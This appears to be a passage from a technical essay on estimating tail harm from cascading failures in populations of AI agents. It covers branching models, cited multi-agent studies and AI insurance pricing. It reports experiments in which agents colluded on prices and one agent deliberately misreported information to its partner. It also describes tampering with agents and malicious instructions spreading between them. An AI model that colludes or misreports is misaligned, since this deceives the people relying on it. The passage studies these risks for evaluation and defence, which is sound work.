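The simplest model starts with one failure. It triggers R others on average, those trigger R² between them, the next round adds R³, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the expected size of the whole cascade, counting the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The spread of sizes depends on how much the number of triggered failures varies. A common choice is the Poisson distribution, which suits a failure that has many chances to trigger others, each with a small probability. Its variance equals its mean, here R. Let T be the size of the cascade and K the number of failures that the first one triggers. Each of those K failures starts its own cascade with the same distribution as T, so T is 1 plus the sum of K independent cascades. The variance of such a sum is the mean of K times the variance of each cascade, plus the variance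 of K times the square of a cascade's mean size:

Var(T) = R × Var(T) + R × 1/(1 − R)².

Solving for Var(T) gives R/(1 − R)³.

| R | Mean size | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 1 in 660 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 in 40 |

At R = 1, the chance of a cascade of exactly n failures is close to 0.4 × n^(−3/2) when n is large, a power law with exponent 3/2. The chance of exceeding n failures falls only as 1/√n, so the tail index ξ is 2. Every cascade still ends, but the mean size is infinite.

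When R is slightly below 1, sizes follow the same power law up to a cut-off of roughly 2/(1 − R)² and become exponentially rare beyond it. The cut-off is about 200 at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. Halving 1 − R doubles the mean size but quadruples the cut-off, so a small error in R can cause a very large error in estimates of the tail.

Suppose an evaluator traces 1,000 failures and finds that they directly triggered 900 others. The estimate of R is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03 and a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.96. This puts the mean cascade size between 6 and 25, a tolerable range for many purposes. But the chance that a cascade exceeds 1,000 failures is less than one in a billion at the lower end and about one in 320 at the upper end.

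Cascades raise expected harm as well as the tail. In the scattered fleet, ten failures a day start independently. If each sets off a cascade with R = 0.9, the mean rises to 100 failures a day, and the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 100. The mean estimated from tests of one isolated agent would still be ten.

R is also only an average, and agents may differ greatly in how many others they influence. Suppose 99% of failures trigger no others, while the remaining 1% occur in a coordinating agent and trigger 90 others each. R is still 0.9 and the mean cascade size is still 10, but the standard deviation of cascade size rises from 30 to 283.

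When R is above 1, cascades either die out early or keep growing until something stops them. At R = 1.1, again with Poisson numbers, about 82% of cascades die out on their own. An evaluator who plants a single failure in each of five test runs has a 38% chance of seeing all five die out, and might conclude that the population is safe.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Populations are finite, so R falls as a cascade runs out of agents to affect. Agents may have memory, and could pass on an error days later or learn to distrust its source. The model also treats every contact separately, but an agent that receives the same error from three other agents may be much more likely to accept it than one that receives it once. Operators can also intervene, and a filter that stops half of all onward failures would cut R from 0.9 to 0.45 and the mean cascade from 10 failures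 to fewer than 2.

### Cascade sizes in agent populations

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) recorded more than 1.5 million coordination events in populations of 8 to 512 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks under seven communication structures, with five random seeds per setting. An agent could delegate a subtask, revise or contradict another agent's claim, or merge several claims into one. They defined a cascade as everything that traced back to one initial claim.

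The sizes fitted a truncated power law, in which the probability of size x is proportional to

x^(−α) × e^(−x/c).

Here α is the exponent and c sets the scale of the cut-off. The exponent was 2.22 for whole cascades and ranged from 2.16 for bursts of contradiction to 2.71 for merges. For particular combinations of task and communication structure, it ranged from 1.82 to 3.07. A pure power law has a tail index ξ = 1/(α − 1), so exponents between 2 and 3 correspond to ξ between 0.5 and 1, where the mean is finite but the variance isn't. These exponents are well above the 3/2 of a simple branching process at R = 1. Venkatesh and Cui propose an extra mechanism, in which claims that have already attracted activity attract more.

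The fitted curve doesn't seem to describe the largest cascades. Its cut-off scale for whole cascades is 57 events, but the largest cascade had 1,320. A distribution with that cut-off would practically never produce a cascade that large, even in hundreds of thousands of draws. Pooling different tasks and communication structures may have combined several distributions into one. An evaluator who used the fit to estimate the worst case would have arrived at a size far too low for the largest cascade already in the data.

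The average size of the largest cascade grew with the number of agents raised to the power 0.85. This is about a 34-fold increase between 8 and 512 agents, though Venkatesh and Cui describe it as nearly two orders of magnitude. They take this growth as evidence that larger societies produce qualitatively larger cascades. But larger populations also received more tasks, so the largest was taken from more cascades. The largest draw from an unchanged power law with exponent 2.22 grows with the number of draws raised to the power 1/1.22, or 0.82. Venkatesh and Cui note this close match, which suggests that the larger number of draws could explain most of the growth. If the power law had a firm exponential cut-off, the largest cascade would eventually grow only with the logarithm of the number of draws.

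The second dataset comes from MoltBook, a Reddit-style site where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed three weeks of its archive, covering 90,704 agents, and identified 10,323 cascades. Cascade sizes above 104 followed a power law with exponent 2.57 (95% interval 2.54 to 2.60), equivalent to a ξ of about 0.64. The data clearly ruled out an exponential distribution and slightly favoured the power law over a lognormal distribution, but did not distinguish the power law from a truncated one (p = 0.997).

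That missing verdict matters for extrapolation. Suppose two tails start at 104 with exponent 2.57, but one has no cut-off and the other has an invented cut-off scale of 5,000. The chance that a cascade in the tail exceeds 1,000 is 2.9% without the cut-off and 2.0% with it, and the two would be hard to distinguish with a sample of 1,000 cascades. The chance that it exceeds 50,000 is one in 16,000 without the cut-off and less than one in a billion with it. A more precise exponent would not show which tail is right, because that depends on where the cut-off lies, and only cascades near or beyond the cut-off provide much information about its location.

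Both studies also measure activity, not harm. A long series of revisions may be agents fixing an error, and a single mistaken payment does damage without any cascade. Nearly all of the MoltBook cascades are phrases of two to five words that appeared in posts by at least two agents. Some of these phrases may not have spread from one agent to another, since agents built on similar models often choose the same words independently.

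Venkatesh and Cui found that tasks succeeded most often at moderate levels of activity, and that 68% of the most active runs failed. In the largest 1% of cascades, merges made up 8% of events, compared with 19% in a typical cascade, so agents kept opening new lines of argument without reconciling them. They then added a rule that forced a merge whenever this imbalance grew too large. Success rates rose by 2% to 12% in relative terms. The largest cascades also became smaller, so a tail estimate made before they added the rule would no longer apply.

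### From activity to damage

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, come closer to measuring harm. They built a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents and ran each request twice from the same starting state, once normally and once after tampering with part of the system. They scored how far each agent's behaviour departed from the normal run. Their amplification ratio divides the total departure across all agents by the departure of the targeted agents. A separate impact score, from 0 to 1, rates how badly the whole run went.

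| Target of the tampering | Amplification ratio | Total departure | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3.91 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Several agents together | 1.47 | 1.09 | 0.30 |
| Information that agents share | 1.64 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or persistent changes | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.49 |

These are averages without defences. With one compromised agent, the other agents' combined departure was nearly three times as large as that agent's own. This is good evidence that testing the compromised agent alone would miss most of the effect. Some of the other agents' departure may be ordinary variation, though, because language models rarely behave identically in two runs even without tampering.

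The ratio is a poor guide to which attack is worst. It is highest when one agent is compromised, which is the case with the lowest total departure and the lowest impact. When an attack targets several agents, their departures count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards its minimum of 1. The ratio can also mislead when comparing defences. A checker that reviewed each agent's finished work lowered the ratio for a single compromised agent from 3.91 to 2.89, but total departure fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. The ratio fell mostly because the compromised agent's own departure grew. The checker did help by reducing the attack success rate from 58% to 25%, but it also blocked about a third of legitimate requests.

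The seven agents work in largely fixed sequences, and the scores measure degrees of departure instead of counting failures, so 3.91 does not correspond to 1/(1 − R) and does not imply that R is 0.74. The averages also don't show whether a few runs went disastrously wrong.

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy and a financial market with 10 agents each and a social network with 20, using five language models. An extreme event occurred when volatility, or the polarisation of beliefs in the social network, crossed a threshold. To find its causes, the researchers replayed each run with different combinations of actions replaced by safe ones. They then calculated each action's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the final risk across those combinations.

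Replacing the ten highest-scoring actions often lowered the final risk considerably. With GPT-4o mini, the reduction was 45% in the economy and 60% in the market, compared with 8% and 1% when ten random actions were replaced. The reduction was small in some other settings, such as the economy with Qwen-Plus, where it was only 1%. In the economy, most of the risk had usually accumulated long before the event, while in the market and the social network it tended to appear just before. An early warning might therefore be possible in the economy, but calculating the scores requires knowing how the run ended, so they don't show that a monitor could have given one.

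Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, but their measurements only partly support this. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when one agent contributes everything. It averaged 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network, depending on the model. If every agent's contribution were an independent draw from the same bell curve centred on zero, the coefficient for the sizes of the contributions would be about 0.4. Compared with that baseline, contributions were somewhat concentrated in the economy but no more concentrated in the social network than chance would produce.

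The study can't show how often extreme events happen, because for each setting the researchers selected five runs in which one had occurred. After a bad population run, an evaluator could still use the method to decide which agents to restrict, then run the population again to see whether the tail has changed.

### Interaction harms that are common

Some harms from interaction are common enough to appear in a few runs. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 15 kinds of group failure in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* and concluded that such behaviour arises often, "rather than as rare or pathological cases".

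In one experiment, three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 each to produce. They could exchange messages during the ten rounds, but nobody told them to cooperate on prices. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices climbed steadily or stayed at 15 or more. The agents colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions emphasised long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking persona.

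In another experiment, an agent with a full map passed information to a partner that couldn't check it. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. The informed agent misreported values in all eight runs, and on average 56% of its reports were false. In a third experiment, three agents had a project that would fail unless each took a different task. They left at least one task unassigned in 9 of 18 runs, including all three runs in which two of the tasks were especially unrewarding. Huang and colleagues also report conformity in group discussions, where the majority view kept prevailing even when the moderator had initially opposed it.

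The samples are small, so four cases of collusion in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate from 8% to 55%, even if it is reasonable to pool the three sets of instructions. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create temptation, so the rates may be much lower in ordinary use. Still, the results are a strong reason not to treat every harm from interaction as a tail event. If agents misreport in most runs, this adds to expected harm every day, and an evaluator can measure how often it happens in a few dozen runs without extreme-value theory. A tail measure could even distract from such frequent harms. For example, sellers who overcharge every customer by a small amount may do more total damage than a rare cascade, but barely affect the difference between an ordinary day and a bad one.

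However, these experiments mostly record whether a behaviour occurred, so they can't rule out that collusion usually does little harm but occasionally does severe harm, for example when it involves an essential good.

### Predicting a population from its members

Running whole populations takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict cascades from tests of one agent. Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this for a simple kind of cascade in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Each of 1,000 agents, running on the small open model Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The study covered four posts and three types of network. A mistaken belief or a malicious instruction could spread in a similar way, though sharing a post isn't itself a failure.

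They first measured one agent's response in isolation. For every number of contacts k that occurred in the networks, up to 155, and every number m of those contacts that had shared the post, they asked the model 200 times whether it would share. This gave a probability f(m, k). In the population, an agent gets another chance to share whenever one more contact does, so its chance of having shared by the time m contacts have is

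1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

If f were 20% at each of the first three steps, for example, the agent would have a 49% chance of sharing by the third. Baumann and Starnini fed these probabilities into an existing theory of cascades on networks. The theory's predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the initial fraction of sharers at which a post suddenly reached most of the population. The main exceptions were two posts that spread slightly sooner than predicted.

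The prediction worked only because the measurement included the number of contacts. When a fifth of its contacts had shared a post, an agent with 10 contacts almost never shared it, but an agent with 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all numbers of contacts, their predictions for networks with a few very well-connected agents were wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. Most agents in those networks had three to five contacts, while the simple average mainly reflected the rare agents with many. Giving more weight to the common numbers of contacts reduced the error but didn't remove it.

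One result also shows that R measured in the first few steps can wrongly predict that a cascade will die out. On the sparsest network, a new sharer of a post about gun rights directly triggered about 0.79 further shares on average, counting only agents persuaded by a single contact who shared it. A branching process with that R, starting from 1.6% of agents, would reach roughly a tenth of them, but the post reached about 73%. Agents that were not persuaded by one sharing contact were persuaded by two or three, so the cascade became more contagious as it grew.

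Near such a jump, the average outcome is also misleading, because in any single run a cascade either takes off or doesn't. With 100 runs per setting, the standard error of the average share was typically 0.1 percentage points but reached 4 points at the jumps, which implies a standard deviation of about 40 points between runs. The populations that De Marzo and colleagues studied split in a similar way. The prediction is also most sensitive to errors in the measured response near a jump. An operator whose population is close to one would do better to estimate the probability that a cascade takes off, and the damage if it does, than to rely on the average.

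It is unclear how far the method extends to more realistic agents. The agents tested had no memory, saw only how many of their contacts had shared the post, and gave one-word answers. The function f(m, k) therefore described them completely, and Baumann and Starnini say the close agreement is to be expected. Even for these simple agents, the measurements took about two million queries per post, and that number grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Agents that remember past messages, weigh arguments or trust some colleagues more than others would need a separate measurement for each of those conditions. For an agent that does several kinds of work with tools and a long memory, running the whole population may well take less compute.

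## How insurers price losses they have rarely seen

Insurers routinely cover hurricanes and earthquakes worse than any in their claims records. To set a price, they combine the few large losses they have seen with models of how such losses happen, then charge extra for the money they must keep in reserve. Businesses now want similar cover for AI. In a survey from the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, more than 90% of businesses said they needed insurance against AI-related risks.

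### Premiums, capital and pooling

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and profit, and the cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return investors want on the money they provide so that the insurer can still pay claims in a very bad year. The tail of the loss distribution affects the price mainly through this cost.

Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through a mistake by its AI agents. Beyond expected claims, the insurer holds enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, as Solvency II requires, and investors want 10% a year on it. Ignoring expenses and profit, the figures per customer are:

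| | Expected loss | Capital | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customers, independent losses | $10,000 | $9,000 | $10,900 |
| 100,000 customers, independent losses | $10,000 | $800 | $10,080 |
| Any number of customers, all failing together | $10,000 | $990,000 | $109,000 |
| 1,000 customers, a tenth of losses from a shared fault | $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,800 |

Pooling works because independent claims average out. With 1,000 customers, the insurer expects ten claims a year but must be ready for 19. With 100,000, it expects 1,000 and must be ready for about 1,080, so each customer pays for much less capital. If all the customers depend on one model that fails them all in the same 1% of years, the insurer needs nearly $1 million in capital for each customer, however many join.

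In the last row, the shared fault occurs once in 1,000 years on average. That is too rare to affect a 1-in-200-year capital requirement, so the premium is slightly lower than with independent losses, even though the fault would bankrupt the insurer. If the insurer set its capital by expected shortfall at the same level, the premium would nearly triple.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, warns that pooling risks can fail completely when tails are heavy enough. Each new policy then adds exposure to catastrophic loss faster than it adds premiums to cover it.

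### How a catastrophe model works

Claims records usually cover a few decades, so an insurer can't read a 1-in-200-year loss off them. It uses a catastrophe model instead, often from a specialist firm such as Verisk or Moody's. For hurricanes, the model has five parts:

1. The event set lists thousands of simulated storms, each with a path, a strength and an annual probability.
2. The exposure data record where the insured buildings are, how they are built and what they are worth.
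3. Vulnerability functions convert the wind speed at a building into the share of its value that is lost.
4. The loss calculation adds up the damage and applies the deductible and limit in each policy.
5. The exceedance curve gives the chance that a year's loss reaches any given amount.

A real event set is far larger than this invented one, which assumes at most one storm a year.

| Storm | Chance per year | Insurer's loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
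|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 8% | $50 million | 10% |
| Strong | 1.4% | $300 million | 2% |
| Severe | 0.5% | $800 million | 0.6% |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $2,000 million | 0.1% |

The last column is the exceedance curve. The area under it is the mean of L over a year, which insurers call the average annual loss. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results also gives this figure, $14.2 million. The 1-in-200-year loss is the point where the curve drops below 0.5%. This is $800 million, because the chance of losing at least that much is 0.6% and the chance of losing more is only 0.1%.

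An insurer may never have paid a claim for anything like a catastrophic storm. Its model uses meteorology to estimate the storm's probability and relies partly on engineering, including wind tunnel tests of whole houses, to estimate the damage. Claims are most useful for checking the model against moderate storms. If the physics is wrong in a way that matters only for the largest storms, decades of close agreement between the model and claims may not reveal it.

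### Reinsurance layers and policy limits

Insurers pass some of their tail risk to reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurers. Reinsurance is often sold in layers. For example, a reinsurer might agree to pay the part of any loss between $300 million and $800 million. It would pay $500 million for a severe or catastrophic storm and nothing for less costly storms. Its payments would average $3 million a year.

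The insurer's 1-in-200-year loss falls from $800 million to $300 million, which saves about $50 million a year in capital costs at the 10% return used above, so it would gain even if it paid $30 million for the layer. The reinsurer can afford to charge less than the insurer saves because it also covers unrelated disasters, such as earthquakes in Japan. Spreading risk this way may not work for AI agents, because customers in Florida and Tokyo may be running the same model. The layer is also capped, so in a catastrophic storm the insurer would still have to pay $1,500 million itself.

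Policy limits cap what an insurer can lose. If a policy has a limit of $50 million, the insurer pays $50 million whether the customer's agents do $60 million of damage or $6 billion. The rest falls on the customer, or on the people harmed if the customer can't pay. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that uninsured digital risks will be hardest on smaller firms, which can't build strong defences or absorb large losses.

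A limit on each policy doesn't cap the insurer's total loss. If one fault affects 1,000 customers, each with a $50 million limit, the insurer could owe $50 billion. Insurers manage this accumulation risk by tracking how many customers a single event could affect.

### A catastrophe model for AI agents

An event set for AI agents might include a long outage at a model provider, a faulty update and a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent. The exposure data would list which customers use which models and what those agents are allowed to do. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks these dependencies across the agent economy, although market-share estimates give a rough idea of them.

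Tests of whole agent populations could assess vulnerability, as wind tunnel tests do. Evaluators could corrupt one agent's output, as Rahman and colleagues did in their simulated financial service, and measure the damage. Trout and colleagues recommend this kind of "chaos testing" and want insurers to use evaluation scores in place of some of the missing claims data.

The hardest part is estimating each event's annual probability. A sandbox test can show what happens after a malicious instruction arrives, but not how often one will arrive. That depends on attackers, who, unlike storms, respond to defences. The probability of a faulty update depends on a few companies' testing practices, which may change within months. Trout and colleagues call for formal AI disaster scenarios with 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year losses. Without a credible frequency, an insurer can still use a scenario to check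 whether it would survive the loss, but can't place the scenario on an exceedance curve.

By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had used very little data to estimate the rate of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years. A government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000, but a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The insurers employed engineers and inspected plants, so this is good evidence that technical judgement can partly make up for a lack of claims data. It is weaker evidence about the far tail, because estimating how often serious incidents happen is easier than estimating the cost of the worst one. Reactors also change more slowly than AI agents. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents.

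Their proposed formula for the premium is

severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading / (1 − profit margin).

Most of these terms describe the individual customer, but the accumulation loading depends on the other customers in the portfolio, and it can matter more than all the other terms. In the first table, it would be 1.09 for 1,000 independent customers and 10.9 if they all failed together, although testing any one customer's agents would give the same results in both cases.

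Exposure is also changing quickly. An analysis in the report found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. The data are noisy and mix very different kinds of incident, but they illustrate why an insurer would want to charge by usage. They don't show whether the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Trout and colleagues think they are, citing early lawsuits over an invented refund policy and later ones over wrongful deaths.

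### The precedent of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have already faced most of these problems. In 2017 the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence estimated that an extreme disruption to cloud services would cost $53 billion on average, with a range of about $15 billion to $121 billion. That range reflects uncertainty about the scenario's cost, not its likelihood. In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter compared several vendors' models of the cyber market and found that their estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss differed by a factor of about two.

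Estimates of a loss can differ even after the event. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers. The modelling firm CyberCube put insured losses at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Another firm, Parametrix, estimated that the outage had cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Trout and colleagues put total US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. These figures cover different groups, so they don't necessarily conflict, but counting only insurance claims would have missed most of the harm.

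Cyber modellers have to judge which companies share a supplier, how long a disruption would last and whether backups would work, because they have no equivalent of the physics used in storm models. Models of AI agents would need the same judgements, plus assumptions about how the agents affect each other.

Reinsurers take about half of all cyber premiums, according to Trout and colleagues, and insurance covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured business. A market can evidently operate for years while its models give conflicting estimates, but it does so partly by leaving much of the loss with customers.

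### AI cover in 2026

Much of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues put this "silent" share at over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. An insurer may therefore be liable for agents' mistakes without having charged for them. Cyber insurance had the same problem after the NotPetya attack of 2017, and Lloyd's responded by requiring clearer wording in property insurance.

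Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Several large insurers have filed their own, and regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Other insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

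*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers specialise by threat, such as declining model performance, invented facts or deepfake fraud. The comparison is based on public descriptions rather than contracts, so it shows what insurers advertise, which may be more than they would pay for.

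Trout and colleagues consider the market's dependence on a few model providers the only new barrier to insurance. Insurers already know how to handle a very large loss at one company, but a fault at a provider could produce claims from many companies and insurers at once. They report that three providers account for more than 80% of the enterprise market for model access.

Counting providers isn't enough. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration is dependence on a common provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation occurs when separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic, even without a common provider. Because there would be no outage, a correlated failure might first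 appear as a pattern in complaints or lawsuits.

The report sorts AI risks into four zones:

| | Losses stay limited | Losses can spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| Causes well understood | Existing insurance can in principle cover them | One identifiable cause can affect many companies |
| Causes poorly understood | Errors are hard to trace and liability is unclear | Neither cause nor scale is clear in advance |

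An insurer could calculate a premium for the top right zone, although it might be very high. For the bottom right zone, the insurer would lack most of the event set it needs to calculate one. The framework draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study doesn't measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. Insurers can therefore use the framework to classify risks, but not to work out how much capital to hold.

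### The dispute over accumulation

Insurers and researchers disagree about how serious accumulation already is. Chubb, a large insurer, tells customers to treat AI as a multiplier of risks they already insure, not as a separate category. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, which suggests they don't think one AI failure could bankrupt them.

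Trout and colleagues also give reasons to think accumulation is manageable for now. Most application developers keep a backup from a second provider, and each provider runs several model families that fail in different ways. Frequent updates also remove old vulnerabilities quickly. Much of the remaining exposure is handled by exclusions and low limits, which Trout and colleagues call "blunt (but effective)". No attack that spreads across the whole agent population has yet caused a major loss.

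Others think insurers are pulling back because they can't price the risk. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues quote, described a mistake by a model provider as "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" that insurers can't readily price. A report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla, covered by Asia Insurance Review, argues that loss histories and other standard tools become unreliable for systemic AI risk. Zurich's earlier paper, *How Do We Navigate a Safe AI Transformation*, similarly places correlated failures, concentration and cascades at the limit of what private insurers can cover.

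The two sides are partly describing different products. The exclusions are mainly in general liability insurance, while the clarifications are in cyber insurance, where insurers have more experience with digital failures. Accumulation may also be manageable for insurers because they have declined to cover it, which protects their balance sheets but does not make a shared failure less likely or less harmful.

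To apply an exclusion for faults in an upstream model, an insurer has to show that the model caused the loss, rather than something else such as the customer's own settings. Trout and colleagues warn that this is often impossible without good logs. After a large failure, many insurers could find that they still owe money for losses they thought they had excluded, so I trust exclusions less than the optimists do.

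Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover worth billions of dollars per company by 2030 if they share data and invest in models. The lead author works for an AI underwriting firm, which is some reason to be cautious about the date. For disasters costing more than about $50 billion, they expect almost no private cover and recommend government support, among other measures.

### What a premium reveals about tail harm

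An outsider can learn less about tail harm from a premium than its calculation might suggest. A premium combines expected loss and capital costs in one number, so a high one could reflect frequent small claims or the risk of a rare disaster. It also changes with competition between insurers, even when the risk stays the same. It reflects only the harm the insurer would pay for, after exclusions and up to the policy limit, so a low premium on a policy with a $50 million limit is no evidence that a $6 billion loss is unlikely.

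The price of a high layer is more informative. If a reinsurer charges $30 million a year for the $500 million layer in the storm example, and isn't selling at a loss, it must think the chance of paying out the whole layer is at most 6%. The true figure is 0.6%, so the bound is loose, but prices for several layers would give bounds at several points on the exceedance curve. Such prices for AI agents would be useful evidence about what insurers believe, but the present market has limits of $50 million per policy, so it offers little information about losses in the billions.

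Premiums can also push customers towards the same model. If insurers give a discount for using the model with the best test scores, each customer who switches to it lowers its own expected loss. But if most of the market switches, one fault could affect all of them. A well-calculated accumulation loading, which is an extra charge for losses that could hit many customers at once, would offset the discount. To calculate it, an insurer needs to know which models its customers use and how often those models fail together.

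## Estimating tail harm for a whole population

An insurer needs multiple runs of whole populations of agents, or a good substitute, to estimate how often one model's failures will hit many customers at once. Each run gives only one observation of a fault the agents share, however many agents use the model.

### What counts as one observation

Population runs can share causes too, because every run of one model version has that version's faults. Suppose harm per agent varies between versions, between runs of the same version, and between agents in the same run. With V versions, R runs of each and N agents per run, the average harm per agent has a variance of

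σ_V²/V + σ_R²/(VR) + σ_A²/(VRN),

where the three σs are the standard deviations between versions, runs and agents. Adding agents shrinks only the last term. If the standard deviations are $3, $10 and $100, an evaluator who can afford 100,000 agent-runs could get the following results.

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One run of 100,000 agents | $10.4 |
| 100 runs of 1,000 agents | $3.2 |
| Ten runs of 1,000 agents for each of ten versions | $1.4 |

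This assumes the size of the population doesn't change how agents behave. An evaluator who cares only about the current version can ignore the first term, and 100 runs then give a standard error of about $1. But someone who wants to know how often updates are dangerous gets only one observation per update. After 20 updates without a disaster, the chance that the next one causes one could still be as high as 14%.

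Runs also need fresh tasks, memories and outside conditions. If a thousand runs all start from the same files and saved web pages, they can't include a fault that only a different page would trigger. Reid and colleagues recommend varying the wording of agents' prompts as well, since group behaviour can be very sensitive to small changes. They consider an agent with a reworded prompt or an extra tool effectively a different agent.

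### Runs needed for each measure

Suppose losses follow a generalised Pareto distribution starting at zero, and an evaluator wants a standard error of 10% of the true value, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±20%. The mean then takes 100/(1 − 2ξ) runs. The quantile at level q takes

n = 100 × q/(1 − q) × [ξ/(1 − (1 − q)^ξ)]².

The calculation for expected shortfall also uses the variance of the losses beyond the quantile. For ξ, the table uses a standard error of 0.1 and assumes that the evaluator fits only the largest 5% of losses.

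| Measure | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.4 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 170 | 500 | Finite variance |
| 95% quantile | 210 | 370 | 620 | Losses vary smoothly near the quantile |
| 99.9% quantile | 2,100 | 7,100 | 18,000 | Losses vary smoothly near the quantile |
| Expected shortfall at 95% | 240 | 670 | 2,800 | Finite variance |
| Expected shortfall at 99.9% | 3,200 | 17,000 | 104,000 | Finite variance |
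| Tail index ξ | 2,000 | 2,900 | 3,900 | Largest 5% follow a generalised Pareto distribution |

All these figures assume independent runs under deployment conditions. They are also large-sample approximations, though some rest on very few losses. At ξ = 0.2, only about seven of the 7,100 runs exceed the 99.9% quantile. With so few, the error is nearly 40% in how often losses that large occur, but only about 10% in their size.

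An evaluator could reduce the 7,100 runs to about 4,500 by fitting the tail and extrapolating. The reduction is much larger for rarer losses. Estimating a 1-in-a-million loss would take about 4.6 million runs directly and about 110,000 with a fit, but the estimate would then depend almost entirely on the fitted curve staying accurate far beyond most of the data.

When ξ is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite, so no number of runs guarantees a 10% standard error for the mean or expected shortfall. The table also doesn't apply to the synchronised fleet, whose losses are all either 0 or 1,000. Estimating that fleet's mean loss with a 10% standard error takes about 9,900 runs.

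Published experiments with agents are mostly far smaller. Venkatesh and Cui ran each configuration with only five random seeds, and five runs have a 23% chance of including at least one loss above the 95% quantile. Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and starting share of agents, which would be enough for a mean if ξ were 0. With 12 starting shares, they ran 14,400 cascades in total, which would have been enough for most of the table if all of them had used one combination. Each run took little compute because the agents were so simple.

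Baumann and Starnini also ran simulations in which random draws from the measured responses replaced the language model. These simulations take very little compute, so an evaluator could run millions. But Baumann and Starnini queried the model only 200 times for each situation, which can easily miss a response that occurs less than 1% of the time. If a disaster starts with such a rare response, it might never appear in the simulations, however many the evaluator runs.

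### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting restarts simulations from states that are already close to disaster. It estimates the probability of a disaster by multiplying the chance of reaching a first warning level by the chance of getting from there to a second, and so on. Six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of one in a million.

Suppose the disaster is that 700 of 1,000 agents accept a corrupted instruction, and the evaluator scores each run by how many agents have accepted it.

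1. The evaluator starts 5,400 population runs, and about 540 of them reach the first level, perhaps five corrupted agents.
2. For each of those 540, the evaluator saves the full state of the population at the moment it reaches that level.
3. The evaluator starts 5,400 new runs from the saved states, about ten from each, with fresh random draws. About 540 of these reach the second level, perhaps 15 agents.
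4. The evaluator repeats this up to the sixth level and multiplies the six observed shares.

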